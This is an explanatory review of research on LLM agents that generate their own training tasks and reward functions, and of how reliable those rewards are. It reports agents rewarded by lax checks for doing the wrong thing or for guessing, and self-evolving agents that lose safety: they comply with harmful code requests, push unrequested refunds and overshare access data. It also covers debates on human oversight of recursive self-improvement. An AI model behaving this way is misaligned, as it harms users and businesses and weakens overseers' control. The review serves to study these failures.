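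Training one model on the tasks from all four environments did no better than training separate models, averaging 23.0% compared with 23.5%. When Zhou and colleagues read the trajectories, they found that the agents had mainly learned local rules, such as how to format inputs for the hotel-booking tool or when to ask for a customer's email address and zip code (before checking the account). These rules are useful, but they don't carry over from a shop to a travel planner. Training on three environments and testing on the fourth would measure transfer more directly.

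### How far the data is self-generated

The model wrote the tasks and, in self-improvement, all the trajectories, but people built the tools and databases, and the challenger's prompts contain complete examples of tasks. The training data therefore depended partly on human work, although an announcement on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, describes it as "self-generated data ONLY".

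The small model relied heavily on those examples. In the Retail prompt, a customer asks to cancel an order but, when the agent asks for confirmation, wants to exchange a green steel water bottle for a glass one. Two of the flawed tasks printed in the paper borrow from this example. One repeats the change of mind at confirmation, and the other repeats the water bottle, including the item numbers. Both come from versions of the method without the full set of checks, but even the full set would not necessarily remove a task with a copied idea if its code worked.

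The Web Browsing prompt instead has the challenger use the tools for ten rounds and then write an instruction and the expected answer, such as the department where a named person works. It doesn't require an example solution or failure cases, so the full Code-as-Task format probably doesn't explain the largest gain in the paper. A more likely reason is that the challenger visits the pages and finds a real answer before it writes the question, while PAE is given only the landing page.

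The self-improvement also stops after one round. The researchers never train the challenger or use the improved executor to write more tasks. Nothing makes the tasks harder as the executor improves, which was the purpose of the reward in asymmetric self-play.

### Training the challenger

Several systems from 2026 change this part of the method. Facebook Research's *Autodata*, whose authors include Weston, Li and Sukhbaatar, notes that self-challenging and earlier methods control data quality only through filtering, evolution and refinement. According to arxiviq's summary, *Autodata*'s agent tests the data on a solver, analyses the failures and revises its recipe, while an outer loop improves the system's prompts.

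Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-R0*, train the challenger with reinforcement learning. The challenger invents a request, a set of tools and the correct tool call. Its reward for difficulty is highest when the solver gets between 25% and 75% of its attempts right. The two models take turns training for three rounds. On five tool-calling benchmarks, this raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 24.85% to 47.84%. With an untrained challenger, the solver reached 41.65%, so most of the gain didn't depend on training the challenger. The smaller models stopped improving after about three rounds. These tasks are also simpler than Olivia's return, because the solver only has to match the correct calls and never acts on a database.

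*Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026) reports that a fixed task writer gives limited gains for agents that answer questions by searching, and can make results worse on some benchmarks that require several linked searches.

Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Explorer-Zero*, where they ran self-challenging as a baseline in three other environments. ALFWorld simulates household chores in text, ScienceWorld simulates science experiments, and AppWorld simulates everyday apps. The AppWorld results below are for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the others are for a 4-billion-parameter one.

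| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| Self-challenging | 66.4% | 35.7% | 51.9% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |

This is better evidence for self-challenging than the original Airline and Retail results, since a different team got large gains with newer models. Explorer-Zero did even better. Its challenger completes its own task, and the solver succeeds if it makes the same changes to the environment, much as in asymmetric self-play. The challenger also saves checkpoints, and a failed attempt earns partial credit for each checkpoint it reaches.

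Like InfoPO's influence score, partial credit gives the solver something to learn from when its attempts would otherwise all get the same reward. With rewards of 0 or 1, a solver that succeeds with probability $p$ gets the same reward in all of $G$ attempts with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For a task the solver completes 5% of the time, eight attempts all get the same reward about 66% of the time. Checkpoints can still separate failures that made progress from those that didn't.

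The checkpoints seem to matter more than training the challenger. Without them, Explorer-Zero scored 24.7% on ScienceWorld and 45.8% on AppWorld, below self-challenging on both. Removing them also changes the kind of task the challenger writes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit.

### Building whole environments

A self-challenging agent still needs an environment that somebody else has built. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, have one model write the environment too, as a program with its own tools, database and checks, and then learn to act in it. The model also writes a hint $h$ for each environment $e$. Part of its reward as designer is the difference that the hint makes to the average result:

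$$r_D(e) = \bar{r}_A(e \mid h) - \bar{r}_A(e)$$

An environment scores near 0 if it is impossible, because the hint doesn't help, or if the agent has already mastered it. The rest of the reward favours environments in which the agent succeeds 40–60% of the time. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on three tool-use benchmarks rose from 53.3% to 61.1%.

In SPADE, Liu, Yu and colleagues use the same weights for both roles, although Acikgoz and colleagues lost 17.4 points when they tried that in Tool-R0. SPADE adjusts the rewards separately for each role, which may explain the difference. It also gives the designer passages from human-written documents. In experiments with games, a measure of the environments' diversity was 0.68 with the documents and 0.04 without them, so the model still depended on people for new ideas.

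*WEFT* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2026) continues checking tasks after the attempts begin. One agent reads the failed attempts and determines whether the fault lies with the policy, the environment, the task or the verifier. Another agent repairs the faulty part, and new attempts test the repair. Three rounds reduced the rate of tool-call errors in the training trajectories by 45.5% and raised scores on three benchmarks by 3.65 to 5.25 points. The Code-as-Task checker can only find problems that its example solution or failure cases reveal, while *WEFT* can also use the executor's attempts to find them.

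Self-generated tasks can also be useful without training. In Daedalus, a solver attempts tasks that another agent has written, and a third agent turns the solver's failures into short pieces of advice. The system keeps a piece of advice only if the solver then succeeds three times in a row with it. On AppWorld, this advice raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 44.3% to 60.2%. Advice that Edy and colleagues generated with Qwen models helped GPT-5.4-mini about as much. If agents mainly learn local rules from their practice tasks, as they did in the self-challenging experiments, writing those rules down may preserve them with less compute than changing the model's weights.

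## How far can rewards that an agent writes for itself be trusted without people?

A self-challenging agent gets its reward from a verification function it wrote itself. One of the researchers read attempts at tasks in Retail, the simulated online shop, to find out how often such rewards are right.

### The human check

Zhou and colleagues compared four task formats: PAE, which has no verification function; an instruction with a verification function; an instruction with a verification function and an example solution; and full Code-as-Task, which adds failure cases. The 8-billion-parameter Llama attempted tasks in each format, and the reader looked for two kinds of error. In a false positive, the agent gets a reward of 1 without doing what the customer asked, such as when it returns an item that the customer wanted to exchange. In a false negative, it gets a reward of 0 because the task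 is faulty, such as when the order doesn't exist.

The main text gives 50 attempts per format and the appendix gives 200. The smaller number is more likely, since four formats with 50 attempts each make 200 in total. The whole job took eight hours, which allows 2.4 minutes for each of 200 attempts. With 200 per format, that falls to 36 seconds, too little time to read a conversation of up to 15 steps and the code that checks it. The appendix also defines false negatives more broadly, counting ambiguous tasks and faulty verification functions as well as the impossible tasks described in the main text.

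PAE produced many false negatives because its tasks were often vague or impossible. Adding a verification function helped only slightly. Requiring an example solution that passes the function cut false negatives sharply but produced more false positives. Adding failure cases eliminated the false positives, though many false negatives remained.

The extra false positives came from the filter. In one flawed task, a customer wants to exchange a green steel water bottle for a glass one, and the verification function looks only at the status of the order:

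```python
order = get_order_details("#W1787190")
success = order["status"] == "pending (item modified)"
```

If the verification function is lax, an agent that exchanges the wrong item still gets the full reward, and the example solution passes easily. A strict function rejects the example solution if either the function or the solution contains a mistake, and a small model makes many mistakes.

Keeping only tasks with a passing solution can raise the share of verification functions that accept anything. Only about one in five tasks with runnable verification code also had a passing solution. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runnable functions accept anything (the 50 is made up). All 50 would pass the filter, along with about 150 of the other 950, so the share of useless functions would rise from 5% to 25%. Adding failure cases that each function must reject removes these functions.

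A sample of 50 can't show that false positives never happen. If the true rate were 5.8%, such a sample would still contain none about one time in twenty. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the rewarded attempts, so the error rate among those is what matters for training. That rate could be higher, because the untrained model probably earned few rewards. If it earned ten, finding no errors among them would be compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. The reader also saw the reward and the verification function while judging each attempt, which may have made the reader more likely to agree with them.

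### Missing information

Most of the remaining false negatives came from incomplete instructions. In one example from the paper, a customer wants to return a smart thermostat and gives its item number and a PayPal account, but the instruction contains no name, email address or order number. The executor has to identify the customer before it can open the customer's account. Asking doesn't help, because the simulated customer is told not to invent missing details.

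The automatic checker can't detect this because it runs the example solution, which already contains the order number. It only confirms that the task is possible for someone who has seen the database. Removing order numbers from the instructions may have made the problem worse, since the executor can then find the order only if it knows who the customer is.

In rejection fine-tuning, false negatives do less harm than false positives, because the model trains only on attempts marked as successes. But a vague task can do more damage if guessing sometimes works. Zhou and colleagues mention the instruction "Help me return one of my latest orders". If the customer has two recent orders and can't say which one to return, an agent that guesses will pick the one in the verification function about half the time. Those attempts count as successes, so the model learns to guess, the habit SWEET-RL was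 supposed to correct.

Repeated attempts can expose some faulty tasks. *SearchArt* (2026), a pipeline that creates tasks for search agents, has a model with search tools try each question several times. If at least one answer matches the reference, the question goes on to stricter checks, with priority for questions that the model gets right no more than half the time. Self-challenging already makes 15 attempts at each task. The thermostat task would fail this test, but the task with two orders would probably pass because some guesses succeed. The test also rejects some valid tasks. A task that the model solves 5% of the time has a 46% chance of failing all 15 attempts.

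### Tasks guided by hand

To see how much better the tasks could be, Zhou and colleagues built "oracle" tasks for the Calculation environment. For each of four groups of tools, they wrote five seed tasks modelled on the benchmark's test tasks. The small Llama used detailed documentation of how the tools work to write similar tasks, then tried to solve each one 16 times. The researchers kept tasks where 25–50% of the tries gave the same answer, used that answer as the reference, and inspected the tasks by hand.

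Zhou and colleagues then trained one model on 800 oracle tasks and another on 800 self-challenging tasks, using the same settings for proximal policy optimization (PPO), an online reinforcement learning method. The oracle tasks gave better results. They attribute the gap to false negatives, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The oracle tasks were also closer to the test tasks, and the selection by agreement removed very easy and very hard ones. No one counted false negatives in Calculation, which has no customer accounts and may have fewer false negatives than Retail.

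People contributed only 20 seed tasks, some documentation and an inspection to the oracle tasks. An inspection can find errors that the Code-as-Task filter misses, because the filter only tests whether the pieces of code agree with one another, not whether they match the instruction. If the challenger confuses exchanges with returns, it can write an instruction to exchange a lamp, a function that checks for a return, a solution that returns the lamp, and three failure cases with the wrong item number. The task will pass the filter, although a person would notice the mistake at once.

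Even a function that matches its instruction may not reward what people want. The instruction describes what the customer wants, and in the Retail prompt's example the agent carries out every request. An agent trained on tasks like this gets rewards for completing returns and exchanges but little practice at refusing requests that break the shop's rules.

### Safety after self-training

Zhou and colleagues measured only whether their agents completed tasks, not whether they stayed safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful requests from standard test sets before and after training with Absolute Zero, a method in which one model both invents coding problems and solves them. Every model responded safely less often after the training. A 70-billion-parameter Llama that had trained on planning tasks in automatically generated environments also became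 less safe.

The researchers then repeated the Absolute Zero training on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually. Absolute Zero checks answers by running code, so safety can decline even when the rewards are correct. Rewards for solving coding problems give a model no reason to keep refusing harmful requests. Self-written tasks may not be the cause, since the study compares each model with its earlier self and not with one trained on human-written tasks. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) note in *SEABench* that earlier work found fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety.

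Agents can also change without updates to their weights, by saving lessons from past tasks. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model collect strategies over three rounds of software tasks. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had these strategies in its prompt, and 54.4% afterward. The share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

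In another experiment, the researchers gave leading models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and the feedback each case had received. In more than 60% of the test cases, models including Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had earned good feedback before but went against the interests of the user or the business. In one illustration, a service agent learns that customers like refunds and starts offering them to people who haven't asked. The researchers wrote the 40 cases by hand to reveal this problem, so the figure is a poor guide to how often it happens in practice.

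Das and colleagues built a more controlled comparison with SEABench, a benchmark of 48 task sequences for a personal assistant. In each sequence, the agent first does five ordinary tasks and may change its instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback. This feedback covers only whether the agent completed a task, not whether it did so safely. The researchers then turn off further changes and give the agent five tasks that test safety. A second agent that hasn't changed itself takes the same tests.

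The agents that had changed themselves completed more of the later tasks in all but one comparison. They also had safety failures in every comparison, while the unchanged agents had none. In one example, a rule that had been useful earlier led the agent to share access information that the recipient didn't need. But the researchers revised the tasks to find cases where the changed agent failed and the unchanged one stayed safe, so the results show that such failures exist but not how common they are. Das and colleagues also found that monitoring the agents' written reasoning could prevent unsafe behaviour with few false alarms, so some oversight may not need a person.

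Accurate rewards don't guarantee better performance either. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that save lessons from web-browsing tasks, and told them truthfully whether each attempt had succeeded. With one method, the success rate on a standard set of tasks rose by 1.5 points when the tasks came in their usual order, which starts with easier ones, but this gain was small enough to be due to chance. When the order was shuffled, the rate fell by 4.5 points.

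Ye and colleagues found that some saved lessons advised using programming interfaces, although the agent could only use a browser. They suspect that vague tasks and missing information about the environment cause such wrong lessons. Clearer descriptions, detailed scoring criteria and feedback from the environment recovered 31% of the loss. So an agent can receive the right reward and still misunderstand why it succeeded, which is the credit assignment problem again, this time across tasks.

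### The case for co-improvement

The 2025 papers mostly leave safety to later work. In the self-challenging paper, Zhou and colleagues write that their models still struggle with fairly simple tasks such as booking flights, but that similar methods with stronger models might produce superhuman capabilities. They call for research on preserving human values while models improve themselves. SWEET-RL mentions that malicious attacks and unexpected behaviour could be problems when agents take over human tasks, and leaves both to future research.

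In their December 2025 position paper, Weston and Jakob Foerster propose "co-improvement", in which people build AI that does research with them, instead of AI that improves itself alone. They expect AI to eventually surpass people at every task, including AI research, but think that is still some time away. For now, people and AI are good at different things, so they should make faster progress together.

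To support this, Weston and Foerster cite breakthroughs that combined new data with new methods, such as AlexNet, a neural network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures. Researchers reached these breakthroughs through many smaller results and dead ends, so anything that makes them better at research should bring the next one sooner. Weston and Foerster also note that AI became better at coding after developers worked specifically on it. They expect the same for research collaboration if developers create benchmarks and training data for every step from choosing a problem to analysing errors.

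On safety, they argue that an autonomous system may pursue a badly specified goal. For instance, it might "solve AI" in a way that ignores human needs. People who take part in each step have more chances to notice a problem and change direction, and can also use AI to find flaws in AI systems and develop better safety methods.

The argument about speed weakens over time on Weston and Foerster's own assumptions. If AI keeps overtaking people in more areas, waiting for a human partner will eventually slow the research down. The historical examples also don't compare mixed teams with AI working alone, because no AI could have done that research at the time. The safety argument can hold even if co-improvement is slower, but it requires people to understand the work well enough to steer it. Weston and Foerster also expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve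 itself, so their proposal would give people more influence along the way but wouldn't prevent such a system.

Their table of open problems lists the quality and correctness of tasks, diversity, and generalization beyond synthetic tasks for self-challenging agents and similar methods. It lists the reliability of self-generated judgments only for self-rewarding models, but the human check suggests that this is also a problem for self-challenging agents.

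### Can people stay involved?

In *Import AI 437*, an issue of a newsletter about AI research, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calls co-improvement a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve. He reads the paper as a reaction to the likely arrival of automated AI research, and wonders whether its proponents are "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist". Clark doesn't spell out his reasons, but one is probably competition, since a company that can automate its research has little incentive to wait for people.

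The game theorist Vincent Conitzer gives more specific reasons for doubt in his November 2026 essay, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* He writes that an ordinary user can now have an AI system train a small language model from scratch with a single prompt. When Conitzer asked for improvements, the system tried and evaluated several, with some success. The resulting model was poor, partly because the system had little computing power, but AI systems clearly no longer need a human partner to carry out routine research steps.

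Conitzer considers human involvement essential for good judgment, but expects it to be hard to maintain if self-improvement is fast and complex. Human approval can also become a formality. A judge may rarely overrule an AI system's "high-risk" label for a defendant, and rejecting a superhuman system's assessment that its successor is safe would be even harder. Conitzer's argument therefore supports Weston and Foerster on why people matter, but casts doubt on whether taking part at each step would give people real control.

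*From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the possibility that self-improvement will fizzle out by itself because feedback and evaluation of the required quality can't grow fast enough. That would give people more time and make their judgment more valuable. The Retail tasks show the difficulty on a small scale, since the filter could discard almost 95% of the drafts and still leave many faulty instructions.

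The position paper and the 2025 papers have compatible methods but partly different aims. SWEET-RL trains an agent to find out what a simulated partner wants, a skill that a research collaborator would need. The self-challenging paper aims to reduce reliance on costly human supervision. In the position paper, Weston and Foerster object to removing people from decisions about where the research should go, and an agent that writes both its tasks and its rewards takes over a small part of those decisions. They don't object to automatic training data, and Weston gave a keynote on self-challenging agents in the same month as the position paper.

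As a compromise, the agent could write the tasks and people could read them before training. At 2.4 minutes each, reading all 12,000 attempts from one environment would take 480 hours. Reading the 800 tasks would take no more than 32 hours, about as long as it took to generate the Retail tasks. A reader would probably notice that the thermostat task didn't say whose thermostat it was.
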